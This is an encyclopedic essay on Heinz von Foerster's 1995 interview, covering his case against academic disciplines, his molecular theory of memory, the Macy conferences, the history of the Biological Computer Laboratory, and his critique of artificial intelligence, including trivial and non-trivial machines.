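# Heinz von Foerster's 1995 Stanford Humanities Review interview on cybernetics and mind

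## The interview, the man and his case against academic disciplines

Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002) was an Austrian-American physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems, living or built, whose actions feed back to them as inputs and guide what they do next. In 1995 the *Stanford Humanities Review* published a twenty-page interview in which he looked back on his life and work. Stefano Franchi, Güven Güzeldere and Eric Minch asked the questions.

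The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, or circular causality, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. The usual example is a heater with a thermostat. The heater warms the room until the thermostat turns it off, and the room then cools until the thermostat turns it on again, so the heater and the temperature control each other. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took the field's name from the Greek for "steersman", as Hutchinson recounts in *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*, and defined its subject as "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Hutchinson illustrates the field's reach with an automatic anti-aircraft gun and a frog catching a fly, which present engineers and zoologists with a common problem. A science of feedback did not clearly belong to any existing university department, and this bears on nearly everything von Foerster said about those departments.

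### Publication and purpose

Franchi and Güzeldere edited the special issue that carried the interview, "Constructions of the Mind: Artificial Intelligence and the Humanities". It opened with Agre's *The Soul Gained and Lost* (1995), a nineteen-page essay on artificial intelligence as a philosophical project. Other contributors included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the sociologists Harry Collins and Bruno Latour. A short tribute by the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela came just before the interview, and the issue also included a lecture by von Foerster, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991). Franchi, Güzeldere and Minch's *Interview with Heinz von Foerster* opens with the interviewers telling him that they wanted a "multidisciplinary dialogue" between artificial intelligence and the humanities, and thought him the person best qualified to help it along.

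The conversation took place in 1994, according to Riegler's *Act always so as to increase the number of scientific perspectives* (2005). This fits von Foerster's remark to the interviewers that he had seen the whole twentieth century except for eleven percent at the beginning and six percent at the end.

The interview was printed again in 2005, three years after von Foerster's death, in the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*, under the title *From Vienna to California: a journey across disciplines*. Riegler edited the volume, a double issue in von Foerster's honour, and referred readers to the interview for the stages of his life. There is some irony in the presentation, since "a journey across disciplines" is close to the description that von Foerster rejected in his first answer, and the contents page of Riegler's *Special Issue Dedicated to the Scientific Work and Influence of Heinz von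 Foerster* (2005) sorts the tributes under headings such as "Quantum Physics", "Cognition" and "Philosophy". Riegler added, though, that no contribution kept to the methods of a single field.

By the 1990s von Foerster addressed the general public in print mainly through interviews, a habit that the foreword *The Oroborous and the Glass Bead* dates to his last ten years. In them he argues by anecdote and image, so readers have to supply some of the premises themselves.

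### From Vienna to Illinois

Von Foerster studied technical physics in Vienna but left before finishing to work for a firm that made instruments for physics research. According to Müller (2000), whose *A Brief History of the BCL* drew on von Foerster's private archive and long conversations with him, he spent the war on basic physics research that the Nazi regime intended for weapons, though historians know of no military use of his results. In 1944 he submitted a dissertation at the University of Breslau and sat the examinations. The formal award required a "Proof of Aryan Descent", which he could not produce, so he never received the doctorate that some reference works credit him with. After 1945 he earned half his living as a technician in a Viennese communications company and half as a radio journalist. On the side he wrote *Das Gedächtnis* (1948), a small book that applied quantum mechanics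 to memory.

Von Foerster came to America because of the book. A copy reached the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who invited him to present it in 1949 at the Macy conferences, ten meetings on cybernetics that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded between 1946 and 1953. McCulloch also helped him get a post at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster ran an electron tube laboratory there, then founded the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) in 1958 and directed it until he retired in 1975. He and his wife Mai built a house near Pescadero, California, where he wrote and from which he lectured for the rest of his life.

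### "My expertise is no disciplines"

Franchi and colleagues began by listing the fields von Foerster had been involved in, from mathematics and haematology to family therapy, and suggested that his speciality was "transdisciplinarity", or work that crosses fields. He declined the description, saying, "I don't know where my expertise is; my expertise is no disciplines," and recommended dropping disciplinarity "wherever one can".

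His first argument concerns hiring. When a university appoints somebody, it has to call that person a historian, a chemist, a biophysicist or something else. He gives the example of Joe Smith, who is just a human being until a university labels him a biophysicist. Smith must then live up to the label and push away whatever is not biophysics, because otherwise his colleagues will doubt that he is a biophysicist. If he talks about astronomy, they will point him to the astronomy department, "the people over there". Von Foerster concludes that disciplines are "an aftereffect of the institutional situation".

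In von Foerster's version, the post comes first and produces the specialist. This reverses the usual explanation, in which the world contains different kinds of things, different sciences grew up to study them, and universities built departments to match. The label also narrows what Smith does, and the narrower work then confirms the label, as in a feedback loop, although von Foerster does not use that term in this passage.

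Smith's label may not have been a random choice, since von Foerster had carried it himself. In an earlier talk, organism.earth's *Interview on Cybernetics*, the presenter introduced him as a former staff physicist, professor of engineering and professor of biophysics, and as a past president of a foundation for anthropological research. But his career doesn't fit the story well. Illinois gave him a chair in electrical engineering although he had no regular degree, let him spend a sabbatical learning physiology, and then, as far as Müller can tell, allowed him to run the BCL entirely as he saw fit. Labels evidently restrict some people less, especially those with a patron like McCulloch and outside funding.

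His second argument is about meaning and doesn't depend on the existence of universities. He said that practically every sentence is like a millipede, with legs that connect it to a thousand other notions. In his view, talking about a single notion by itself cuts those connections and gives the talk "a built-in sterility".

Von Foerster traced both convictions to his childhood. As a small boy he sat under the piano and listened to the adults. His parents kept an open house and his maternal grandmother an even more open one, full of politicians, writers, journalists and theatre people who argued about what art, politics and philosophy ought to be. He said this world had "no specifics, no disciplines", and that someone who grows up in it has trouble looking at single disciplines afterwards.

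VIAF's entry *Förster, Lilith von 1891-1952*, a library authority record, supports von Foerster's account of the household. It identifies his mother as the daughter of the women's rights campaigner Marie Lang and as a model for the painter Oskar Kokoschka. Some of his details are exaggerated. He credited his grandmother with the first women's journal in all Europe, but Louise Otto's *Frauen-Zeitung* had appeared in Saxony in 1849, before Marie Lang was born. Much of the Vienna he describes also predates him. He places the scene in the late nineteenth century and mentions Mahler, who died six months before von Foerster was born.

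A larger problem is that von Foerster's childhood explains why he found disciplines strange but gives no one else a reason to abandon them. People can talk freely across subjects in a drawing room because no later work has to rely on what they say. He also praised Vienna's "remarkable medical faculty", and medical faculties train, examine and appoint people by field.

### The case for specialists

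In the view von Foerster was attacking, a discipline is a group of people with enough shared training to catch one another's mistakes. When a biophysicist talks about astronomy, astronomers are likely to know which of his ideas were refuted long ago, so sending him to "the people over there" may be the most useful thing a colleague can do. Depth also takes time. If every notion has a thousand connections, nobody can follow them all, and a physicist who spends ten years on three of them may find something that a lifetime of table talk would miss. In the millipede image all connections are equal, but much of scientific training consists of learning which ones matter.

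One of von Foerster's stories supports this reply. The publisher Deuticke asked Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, to report on *Das Gedächtnis*. Schrödinger did not "believe a word" of it but found no mathematical error. In a passage that Riegler quotes, von Foerster told the interviewers that Deuticke cared only about the second finding and printed the book. The timing is slightly awkward, because the book is dated 1948 and the letter from Schrödinger to Deuticke that Müller cites is from 16 December of that year. The book may have been printed very quickly, there may have been an earlier letter, or von Foerster may have misremembered the order of events. In any case, an outsider with no doctorate got a hearing because mathematics has standards that a hostile reader can apply fairly. Von Foerster seems to have accepted this. Riegler describes him as demanding about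 rigour and as a believer in peer review, who objected only when reviewers used it to enforce their personal or political opinions.

It is often hard to tell the two uses apart. In the early 1970s the BCL sought money for a public information system that people could question in ordinary language, and Müller found the anonymous reports on the proposal. A specialist in the physiology of perception doubted that the proposed machines could cope with the known range of human perceptual states. A computer expert wanted a different programming language. Another reader, apparently a social scientist, questioned the social benefit, and a fourth, who seemed close to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the proposal so "incredible" that he hardly knew how to describe his reaction. Müller takes the reports as evidence that multidisciplinary research is precarious, and they do read as if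 they came from a committee of Joe Smiths, each guarding his own field. But the first reader may have been right about perception, and a proposal that spans four fields needs specialists from all four to check it for errors.

Shared training also lets colleagues understand each other without an intermediary. Humberto Maturana, a Chilean biologist who worked at the BCL, told Müller that von Foerster could understand everyone there but that they could not all understand one another, "so he was the center of the BCL". Müller's analysis of who cited whom supports Maturana's account. The laboratory relied on von Foerster's unusual gift for understanding its members instead of the common curriculum a department would have had.

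That made the laboratory fragile. Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, calls the BCL a "foreign body" in the Department of Electrical Engineering, which paid only a fraction of its costs; even the secretary's wages came out of research grants. When military funding for basic research dwindled after 1970, the BCL had no institutional backing to replace it. With the grants gone, the university began to treat von Foerster as the electrical engineer he officially was, and in May 1973 Mai von Foerster wrote to friends that her husband had no wish, at his age, to teach E.E. 101. No successor was available, and the laboratory closed. Franchi reports that ten years later nobody at Illinois remembered it. Krieg (2005), in *The human face of cybernetics*, judges that cybernetics itself "failed both as a concept and a project", and Hutchinson describes it dissolving as research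 money moved to computer science, robotics, cognitive science and artificial intelligence, which put its insights to more immediate use.

It is debatable how much this counts against von Foerster. The BCL closed because funding rules changed, and no referee had refuted its ideas. The episode could even be read as confirming his claim that universities sort people by label. But the closure does undermine his use of the word "aftereffect". Disciplines may begin as a by-product of appointments, but von Foerster's account omits how they then determine which knowledge is passed on, as departments train students, fill chairs when their holders retire and keep a subject alive through a bad decade.

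The reply leaves mostly intact his description of how labels affect people and a narrower version of his point about the millipede. He made that narrower point better in a 1971 paper, which Riegler quotes as saying that the hard sciences succeed "because they deal with the soft problems". Riegler takes "soft" problems to be those that researchers can split into parts, solve separately and recombine. Specialisation suits these problems perfectly, but it works badly when the behaviour depends on the connections between parts. For example, one could study either the heater or the thermostat alone for years without learning why the room stays at twenty degrees.

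For problems of that kind, it is not enough to seat an economist next to an engineer. Technology and Society's *The Next Macy Conference* (2017) contrasts adding up existing perspectives with the more radical Macy meetings, where cybernetics itself was the common project. This is a defensible reading of "no disciplines", but a common project still takes considerable rigor, because it needs a shared vocabulary and some agreement about what counts as a mistake. The BCL had more of both than von Foerster's slogan implies. *Recollections of Heinz von Foerster, a rhetorical genius* describes how a future student, interested in questions that conventional curricula did not address, walked into his office in the last days of 1961. Von Foerster greeted him like an old friend and suggested that he come to Illinois to study with W. Ross Ashby, who had written the textbook on cybernetics.

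## What he recalled of the Macy conferences and his laboratory

When Müller asked von Foerster where a historian of the BCL should begin, he answered, "He'd have to start with the Macy Conference." The theory of memory in *Das Gedächtnis* got von Foerster into the Macy group. The booklet was only forty pages long, according to the University of Vienna's *Heinz von Foerster Bibliographie*, and it sold badly in Austria.

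### A theory of forgetting

A late account of the theory's origin comes from von Foerster (2003), in *Understanding Understanding*, a collection of his papers with a preface that he wrote at ninety. As a schoolboy he could not remember dates, so he drew himself a timeline on a logarithmic scale, where the last ten years took up as much room as the ninety before them. The events he entered came out almost evenly spaced. He guessed that memory fades in a similar way, and that people forget at each moment an amount proportional to what they still hold. If N0 is the number of items at the start and λ the rate of loss, the number left after a time t is

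N(t) = N0·e^(−λt).

This is exponential decay, as in radioactivity. Someone who forgets half of a list in a day forgets half of the remainder the next day. But the timeline does not really support the formula. Events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale thin out in proportion to 1/t, which in the long run is far slower than exponential decay.

After the war, von Foerster came across the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's "forgetting curve" in a Viennese textbook and found that his own formula, which assumed exponential decay, did not fit it. Ebbinghaus had measured how much work he saved when he relearned a list of nonsense syllables. The saving was about 58 percent after twenty minutes, 44 percent after an hour and 21 percent after a month. Exponential decay that began at the same pace would leave less than a fifth after an hour and almost nothing by the next day.

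Von Foerster blamed the tests. Asking people to recite a list also reminds them of part of it, so he reasoned that the curve recorded forgetting and relearning together. A simple way to write this, though not necessarily his own, is to add a term for relearning at a rate r:

dN/dt = −λN + r(N0 − N).

With relearning added, the number of items remembered falls towards N0·r/(λ + r) instead of zero. If r is a quarter of λ, that limit is a fifth of the original list. He wrote that the equation with relearning fitted the data very well.

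Von Foerster's last step was to find something physical that decays at the rate λ. In quantum mechanics, a large molecule in a less stable state has a fixed chance per second of leaving it, so a large population of such molecules decays exponentially. He found that some of these changes take about as long as the forgetting Ebbinghaus measured, and proposed that molecules in the brain carry our memories.

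The argument is ingenious but rather weak, and Schrödinger's mixed verdict on the booklet seems about right. Molecular changes of state can take a tiny fraction of a second or longer than a human lifetime, so some molecule would match almost any rate of forgetting. An extra adjustable rate also makes a good fit easier to get. In the preface, von Foerster wrongly says that Ebbinghaus tested a group of volunteers on the same list over several days. Ebbinghaus was his own only subject, and for the forgetting curve he relearned each list once, after a single interval. The repeated tests that were supposed to rescue the formula did not take place, although silent rehearsal might have the same effect in the equation.

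### New York, March 1949

In the preface, the booklet has little to do with von Foerster's coming to America. Ilse Nelson, his wife's best friend, had escaped the Nazis and settled in New York, and she invited him there. He met McCulloch while looking for work. McCulloch already knew the paper and thought it the only one that matched experimental results with theoretical predictions. In Müller's version, the booklet came first and reached McCulloch "via private channels". Both accounts can be true, but together they suggest that the booklet got von Foerster into the conference and was not necessarily what brought him to America.

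The sixth Macy conference met on 24 and 25 March 1949, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the series. It opened with a message from the mathematician John von Neumann, who was absent. He had calculated that the brain has too few neurons to account for what people can do, and suggested looking for the missing capacity in the chemistry inside the neuron. The logician Walter Pitts then showed that the calculation was invalid. Even so, von Foerster's molecular theory of memory was relevant to the discussion. The published transactions confirm that he presented it, and Pias's *Cybernetics*, a modern edition of those transactions, reprints the paper directly after a talk on neurosis by the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie.

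In his best-known story, the audience received the talk politely, and the group then made him editor of its proceedings, supposedly so that he could practise his English. He found the conference's title dauntingly long and proposed replacing it with "Cybernetics", the word Wiener had used for his book the year before. Everyone agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

Part of this is documented. The organisers had already changed the conferences' title twice, from "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems" to "Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems" and then to "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". The volume for 1949 has "Cybernetics" as its main title and the previous title as its subtitle, and it names von Foerster as its only editor. The volumes from the seventh conference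 onwards also list the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber on the title page.

The rest of the story is supported only by von Foerster's own account. The American Society for Cybernetics traces the naming anecdote to his reminiscences. Müller, who had talked with von Foerster at length, repeats the explanation about his English in a note but cites no document for it. The story is plausible, since a new editor with shaky English had good reason to want a short title, but Wiener's book was already in print, so anyone present could have had the same idea. In the preface, von Foerster left out the naming, the tears and the English lessons, and wrote only that he "edited the resulting volumes".

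He remembered the members with great warmth. The preface describes people with "an absolutely fascinating approach to biology, to life, to work". He recalled that McCulloch called himself an "experimental epistemologist". He introduced Mead as the anthropologist "who made Samoa famous" and her husband, Gregory Bateson, as a philosopher and anthropologist. In his lecture on ethics, he quoted Mead's claim that cybernetics let people from many disciplines talk easily "in a language which all could understand".

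The record is less harmonious. Frank Fremont-Smith, who ran the programme for the foundation, opened each meeting by reminding the group that it still needed a common language, which suggests that Mead was describing a hope. The geneticist Max Delbrück attended once, in 1948, and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". The psychologist Molly Harrower threatened to resign over the treatment of a speaker she admired, and had left by 1949. At the ninth conference the engineer Julian Bigelow dismissed a machine that Ashby had built as perhaps a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what". We know of Bigelow's remark because von Foerster, as editor of the transactions, printed the interruptions and objections along with the lectures, which makes them a more reliable account than his memoirs.

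He was also nearly the only witness with a printed record to consult. The first five conferences left no published proceedings, and he edited the volumes that exist. He also wrote the foreword to Pias's edition.

One of von Foerster's stories about von Neumann shows that his memory could be unreliable. He claimed that von Neumann was among the people who had tried to fool the NumaRete, a counting machine at the BCL, but von Neumann died in 1957, before the laboratory opened. In *Kybernetik in Urbana* (Weston, Müggenburg and Hutchinson 2008), a conversation about the laboratory, the historian Jan Müggenburg raised the problem with Paul Weston, who had built the machine, and Weston replied, "I don't know what Heinz was talking about there." Von Foerster may have confused two visitors or embellished the story over the years. His account of Wiener's tears calls for the same caution until a second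 witness confirms it.

### What the laboratory built

The Macy meetings ended in 1953, and Müller reports that von Foerster looked for a way to carry on their work. This led to the BCL, which opened on 1 January 1958. In its early years, its members built one machine after another because, as Weston recalled, they felt they had to "put reality to our thinking". Murray Babcock, a doctoral student, built a network of artificial neurons whose connections grew stronger with use, and later an "artificial ear" that analysed sound through many filters at once.

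Weston's NumaRete, which counted objects, was the simplest to understand and the most famous. Its top was a twelve-by-twelve grid of photocells, and when somebody laid opaque objects on it, the machine displayed their number a fifth of a second later. According to Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, it cost $1,200 to build in 1961. Weston and von Foerster demonstrated it on national television.

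Asaro explains the circuits under the grid as edge detectors. Each circuit doubled the signal from one photocell and subtracted the signals of two neighbours. The result is 0 when all three are lit (2 − 1 − 1) and when all three are dark, so a circuit responds only where light meets shadow. An object has two edges in any row it crosses, so the number of objects in a row is half the number of edges. A second layer of circuits combined the rows.

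Weston, however, called counting edges a "manifestly flawed" method that could not have done what his machine did. Under a ring, for example, a row of photocells near the top lies beneath one dark stretch, while a row through the middle lies beneath two, and one cannot tell from the edges alone that both belong to the same object. The NumaRete could handle such cases. At an exhibition in the state capital, visitors placed small objects inside the holes of larger ones, and the count was still correct. According to Weston, all the cells under one shadow communicated with each other and responded together, which would allow the machine to count each connected shadow once, whatever its shape.

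Von Foerster used the NumaRete to argue for parallel computation, in which many simple parts work at once, and which he took to be nature's way of computing. Müller describes the device as a simulated network of the idealised neurons that McCulloch and Pitts had invented. Weston denied that it was a neural network, and thought people assumed it was one because its circuit boards looked repetitive. He built the machine, so he is probably right. If he is, the NumaRete showed that parallel circuits can pick out an abstract property such as number, but gave little evidence about how brains do it.

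### Who paid

Of the 25 grants and contracts on Müller's list of sponsors, 15 came from the Air Force, one each from the Navy and the Army, and eight from civilian bodies, including the Public Health Service, which paid for research on white blood cells. The University of Illinois Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster* credits Air Force money with the founding of the laboratory, but the first contract on Müller's list is the Navy's, and it began on the day the BCL opened. Von Foerster remembered "just a little seed money" from the sponsors of his electron tube laboratory.

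Although the military funded the BCL, Müller says that the laboratory never supplied a product that the armed forces used or considered valuable. The Navy's withdrawal ended plans for a NumaRete with 160,000 photocells. Asaro dates the withdrawal to the end of 1963, but on Müller's list the Navy contract stops in July 1961. The list also shows that the BCL managed without military funding from October 1961 until new Air Force grants began a year later, with only the Public Health Service and the National Science Foundation as sponsors. Rowena Swanson, the laboratory's contact at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, was a friend of von Foerster's and visited the laboratory. Weston recalled that the staff would bring out the vacuum cleaner before sponsors came.

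### Why it closed

Müller puts most of the blame on the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that restricted military research money to projects with a direct military use. The grant dates he lists support this: six grants were running in January 1969, one in January 1971 and none in January 1973. But the law did not end the laboratory's military funding at once, since its last Air Force grant began in October 1970 and ran for two years. After that, the only funding came from a small San Francisco foundation, which paid for a course and its book on the "cybernetics of cybernetics", in which the observer became part of the subject.

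The amendment can't be the whole explanation, because it applied to everyone. Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory also depended heavily on Pentagon money, and Weston conceded that it kept its funding and did significant work for at least a decade after the BCL "fizzled out". Stanford had a robot that could find its way among simple shapes, and later did well with language. Sponsors could see these results, whatever von Foerster thought of artificial intelligence as a theory of mind. Relations between the camps were mixed. A BCL member who spent 1968 at Stanford found little respect there for the Illinois work, but Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, visited the BCL several times a year and, in Weston's view, respected von Foerster's ideas.

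Some of the trouble lay in the work itself. Asaro argues that digital simulation overtook the BCL's analog machines, which represented numbers as physical quantities such as currents. To extend Babcock's research, another laboratory had to spend months building a copy of his machine, and the copy might behave differently from the original. Researchers could put a program on magnetic tape and run it elsewhere with little change. Weston described the NumaRete in an engineering journal, hoping industry would find a use for it, but the engineers who wrote to him did not understand how it worked.

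The BCL did turn to software. For his doctorate in 1970, Weston devised a way of storing many-sided relationships in a computer, and his program used it to solve a logic puzzle about the crew of a train. The BCL used this work in its plan for a public information system, which anonymous reviewers turned down. A citizen would ask a question and get either an answer or another question that led towards one, and the system would store the exchange. Years later, Müller asked von Foerster what the chances of success had been, and he said, "Extremely good." That is hard to believe, because PLATO, the university's computer network for teaching, gave Weston 150 words of memory when he used it, and the public had to wait about fifty years for machines that could answer such questions reliably enough to be useful. The reviewers were probably right to doubt that the BCL could build the system, even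 if the idea was good.

At Illinois, the laboratory had lost its protectors. William Everitt, the dean of engineering who had backed von Foerster, retired, and Weston recalled that the new leadership "couldn't stand the sight of us". Students in a course von Foerster taught had produced *The Whole University Catalog*, an irreverent guide to the campus, and in 1970 a state senator called him to testify about its "dirty, filthy material". According to *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013), von Foerster said in a later book of conversations that only tenure had saved his job and that the catalogue was a thorn in the administration's eye. The 2001 preface does not mention the quarrel or the closure. The scandal may explain why the university made no effort to rescue the BCL, but the laboratory stayed open for several years afterwards and closed only when the grants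 ran out.

His retirement was more a result of the closure than a cause of it. He asked to retire in June 1974, when he could see no way to pay for the laboratory, and Weston thought he had no practical alternative. In July 1975 Mai von Foerster wrote to friends that her husband was like an amputee with phantom pain. Hundreds of people still wrote to him for articles and recommendations, and he tried to answer them all without staff.

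The university seems to have recovered from the loss faster. Müller cites a report by Franchi and colleagues that nobody there remembered the BCL ten years later. That can't be literally true, because Weston stayed on in the electrical engineering department, and so did Ricardo Uribe, who had joined the BCL in 1973. Hutchinson says Uribe taught generations of the department's students. Asaro, who first encountered cybernetics in 1995, found the BCL's papers in the library basement through a seminar taught by the composer Herbert Brün, another veteran of the laboratory. But the report describes the institution well. According to Open Humanities Press, the university gave the BCL almost no official attention for 35 years, until the artist Kevin Hamilton made a permanent exhibit about it in 2010. Hamilton had been teaching at Illinois for two years before he learned of the laboratory from a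 documentary film.

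## What he held against artificial intelligence and cognitive science, and the replies

Franchi and colleagues brought up artificial intelligence in the first sentence of their interview, but von Foerster did not mention it in his opening answer. He talked about Joe Smith, his grandmother's house and the millipede, and only the millipede bears directly on the science of mind. If a notion becomes sterile when it is cut off from the thousand others connected to it, then a researcher who studies memory apart from perception and learning may end up studying something other than memory.

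That is the main argument of von Foerster's *Thoughts and Notes on Cognition* (1970), which names artificial intelligence as a target. The paper seems to have come out of a 1969 conference on cognitive studies and artificial intelligence where, in Müller's reading, von Foerster and Maturana were responding to each other. The BCL competed for money with the laboratories he criticised, but his objections don't depend on that.

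### Words lent and borrowed back

People often describe things in human terms. A screw has a head, a vise has jaws and a chair has legs. Von Foerster did not object to this and thought it could be useful, since someone who calls a fox "sly" knows to expect a contest of wits rather than strength. By 1970 people were also describing computers in human terms, but they used words for intellect rather than character. He had never heard anyone call a computer "valiant", but people spoke of its memory and said that it solved problems and proved theorems.

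He objected that engineers then forgot they had lent the words and came to believe that the mental functions were really in the machines. Some biologists, who had no comprehensive theory of the mind, then borrowed the words back. Because engineers called a recording device a memory, these biologists searched the brain for something like a magnetic tape or a hologram. They had only the shared word to go on, since nobody had shown that human memory records anything.

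Memory was von Foerster's main example, and he was still using it in the preface he wrote at ninety. He objected to treating memory as a store, because a store gives back what somebody put into it, whereas remembering turns an experience into something else, such as a sentence. A furrier who stores your mink coat for the summer should return the coat in the autumn, not a sheet of paper that says "your mink coat". But when someone asked von Foerster what he had eaten on a flight, he answered with the words "scrambled eggs". He added that a store needs something to search it. If the brain kept a catalogue of pictures, a "little demon" would have to find the right one before he could greet Uncle Joe, and the demon would need its own memory to know where to look.

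Von Foerster's objection about the demon is weaker than his objection about the eggs, because a computer can calculate where a record is from part of the record's content. The procedure works without any knowledge of Uncle Joe.

He dealt more briefly with the words "problem" and "information". He said a computer is a "problem solver" only in the sense that a hammer is, because the problems are ours. Researchers who concentrate on finding solutions may therefore never ask what makes something a problem, or why anyone wants to solve it. A library system stores books and microfiche, which yield information only when a human mind looks at them. To von Foerster, calling it an "information storage and retrieval system" was like calling a garage a "transportation storage and retrieval system". The joke was partly about his own work, since in a footnote he credits an Office of Education grant whose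 title, on Müller's list of sponsors, ends in "Information Storage and Retrieval".

### One faculty at a time

Von Foerster thought the borrowed vocabulary made it too easy to divide the mind into separate parts. He regarded learning, remembering, perceiving and predicting as aspects of one process, cognition, and followed Maturana in holding that they all serve to keep the organism working as a unit. In his view, a researcher who isolates memory ends up studying recording, and isolating learning or perception similarly reduces it to change or input. Machines can record, change and take in input, but the researcher has replaced the original question with an easier one.

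Good evidence supports part of this. People sincerely remember events that never happened, which is hard to explain if memory is a recording. Riegler argued from false memories and experiments on childhood amnesia that memory is inseparable from the rest of cognition.

But von Foerster went further, writing that the mind has no particular section for memory, counting or language, because "the whole system" does all of them. There was already evidence against this in 1957, when William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient known as H.M. Scoville had removed part of each of H.M.'s temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could not form lasting memories of events, but he talked normally and scored above average on an intelligence test. If surgery can destroy one ability and leave others largely intact, those abilities are separable to some degree, whether or not memory works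 like a tape recorder.

His own first theory is also awkward for him because it was very close to the picture he later ridiculed. *Das Gedächtnis* treated memory as a stock of items that molecules hold and gradually lose. By his account, he disagreed with most of his colleagues about memory in the 1950s, so he must have changed his mind within a few years of presenting the theory in New York.

### The computational reply

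The researchers he criticised did not think a word had fooled them. The *Introductory Note* to the collection *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* describes their position as the classical view that cognition is computation over representations, in which the mind applies rules to internal symbols that stand for things. On this view, the material doesn't matter, just as addition is the same on an abacus or on paper. If this is right, a brain and a computer can carry out the same process, and artificial intelligence and cognitive science are "two sides of the same coin".

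On this view a working program is also a test of a theory. A psychologist can write that new memories interfere with old ones and leave the details vague, but a programmer has to specify every step or the program will not run. An early example was EPAM, which Edward Feigenbaum developed under the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon. Entitled Opinions' *Edward Feigenbaum on Artificial Intelligence* gives its full name as "Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer", a clear example of what von Foerster was complaining about. But the program did not simply record the nonsense syllables it learned, which were the material Ebbinghaus had used. It built a branching series of tests to tell them apart. When it learned a second list, the new branches could lead it to a wrong answer on the first. It therefore "forgot" syllables that it had never erased, and psychologists could compare its mistakes with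 people's.

Scientists can define the words they borrow from everyday life. Physicists did this with "work," which in their sense need not be tiring. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured information by how many messages a source might have sent, regardless of what the messages meant. By that definition a tape does store information, and von Foerster, who used Shannon's measure himself, knew this.

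The reply works only as long as people keep to their definitions. Someone who has measured the information in a page of Finnish has not explained how a Finn understands it. Von Foerster asked how Jim, a friend of Joe's, can look at the marks "Ann is the sister of Joe", learn that she is, and change his attitude towards both Ann and Joe. Shannon's measure doesn't help answer this. A computational theory would have to explain how Jim's representations change, and the programs of 1970 could do so only for a narrow range of sentences.

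Von Foerster used an experiment to show that the choice of words matters. A Polish psychologist repeated Pavlov's dog experiment after taking the clapper out of the bell, and the dog salivated when the assistant swung the silent bell. Von Foerster concluded that the ringing had been "a stimulus for Pavlov, but not for the dog". This is a fair warning against assuming that an animal's input is whatever the experimenter intended. But a computational psychologist could accept the result without changing position, since it shows only that Pavlov had identified the wrong input.

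Some later opinion has moved in von Foerster's direction. The *Introductory Note* reports that most of the old consensus is under threat, including the belief that the body and its actions are not crucial to cognition. Asaro found that cybernetics had a "much more sophisticated" approach to mind than artificial intelligence did. But Müller, who is sympathetic to the BCL, concedes that artificial intelligence did better in the long run than "bionics", the laboratory's alternative.

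### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster also made an argument about prediction in a 1984 paper on management and in a lecture in honour of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of machine. In his introduction to the reprinted interview, Riegler mentioned this distinction only in connection with other people's papers.

A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. If it adds 2, it turns 5 into 7, and it will still do so after a million years on a shelf. Von Foerster thought that Western culture was in love with such machines. Car buyers want a guarantee that the car will stay trivial for the next 100,000 kilometres. When asked what two times three is, a child might prefer to say "green", but schools, which he called "trivialization institutes", teach the child to answer "six".

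A non-trivial machine has an internal state. The output depends on the state as well as the input, and the input can change the state. Two states are enough:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| **State I** | gives 0, stays in I | gives 1, switches to II |
| **State II** | gives 1, stays in II | gives 0, switches to I |

If the machine starts in state I, the inputs A, B, A, B give the outputs 0, 1, 1, 0. The first A gives 0 and the second gives 1, while B does the reverse. Someone who sees only the letters and digits may think the machine is erratic, but it follows a simple rule. From this starting state, it outputs 1 whenever the number of Bs so far is odd.

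Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, points out that non-trivial machines were not new. They are Mealy machines, which the engineer George Mealy described in 1955. Each consists of two trivial machines, which never change what they do. One computes the output from the input and the current state, and the other computes the next state from the same pair. A non-trivial machine is therefore fully deterministic, even if an observer finds it hard to follow.

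A vending machine that keeps count of the coins is non-trivial because the count is an internal state, so having an internal state cannot be what separates minds from machines. The distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines does count against a psychology in which the same stimulus always produces the same response, but not against artificial intelligence, whose programs had internal states from the beginning.

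### Working out the machine from outside

Von Foerster claimed that nobody can discover how a non-trivial machine works by trying inputs and noting outputs, because there are too many possible machines. (The printed lecture calls such machines "analytically determinable", evidently a misprint, since he goes on to argue the opposite.) He gave their number as n^(nz) for n input and output symbols and z states. Four letters and 24 states give 4^96, or about 6.3 × 10^57. Someone who had tested one every microsecond since the beginning of the universe would have covered only a tiny fraction of them.

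He illustrated the point with a story about Ashby, who built a small machine with four inputs, four outputs and four states and told his graduate students to find out how it worked. Von Foerster, who kept late hours, advised them to give up. At six in the morning they were still filling in tables, "pale and green". Ashby then told them there were 10^126 possibilities.

That figure is far too high for the machine in the story. Von Foerster's formula gives too low a number because it counts the possible outputs but not the possible next states. A full description is a table with nz entries, each pairing one of n outputs with one of z next states, so there are (nz)^(nz) possible tables. With two inputs, two outputs and two states, this is 4^4 = 256, the number Nizami gives. For Ashby's machine it is 16^16, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

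Even with that many candidates, the problem is easier than it looks, because the students did not have to test them one by one. A single output can eliminate a large share of them, as in a game of twenty questions. Ashby's machine has a table of only sixteen entries.

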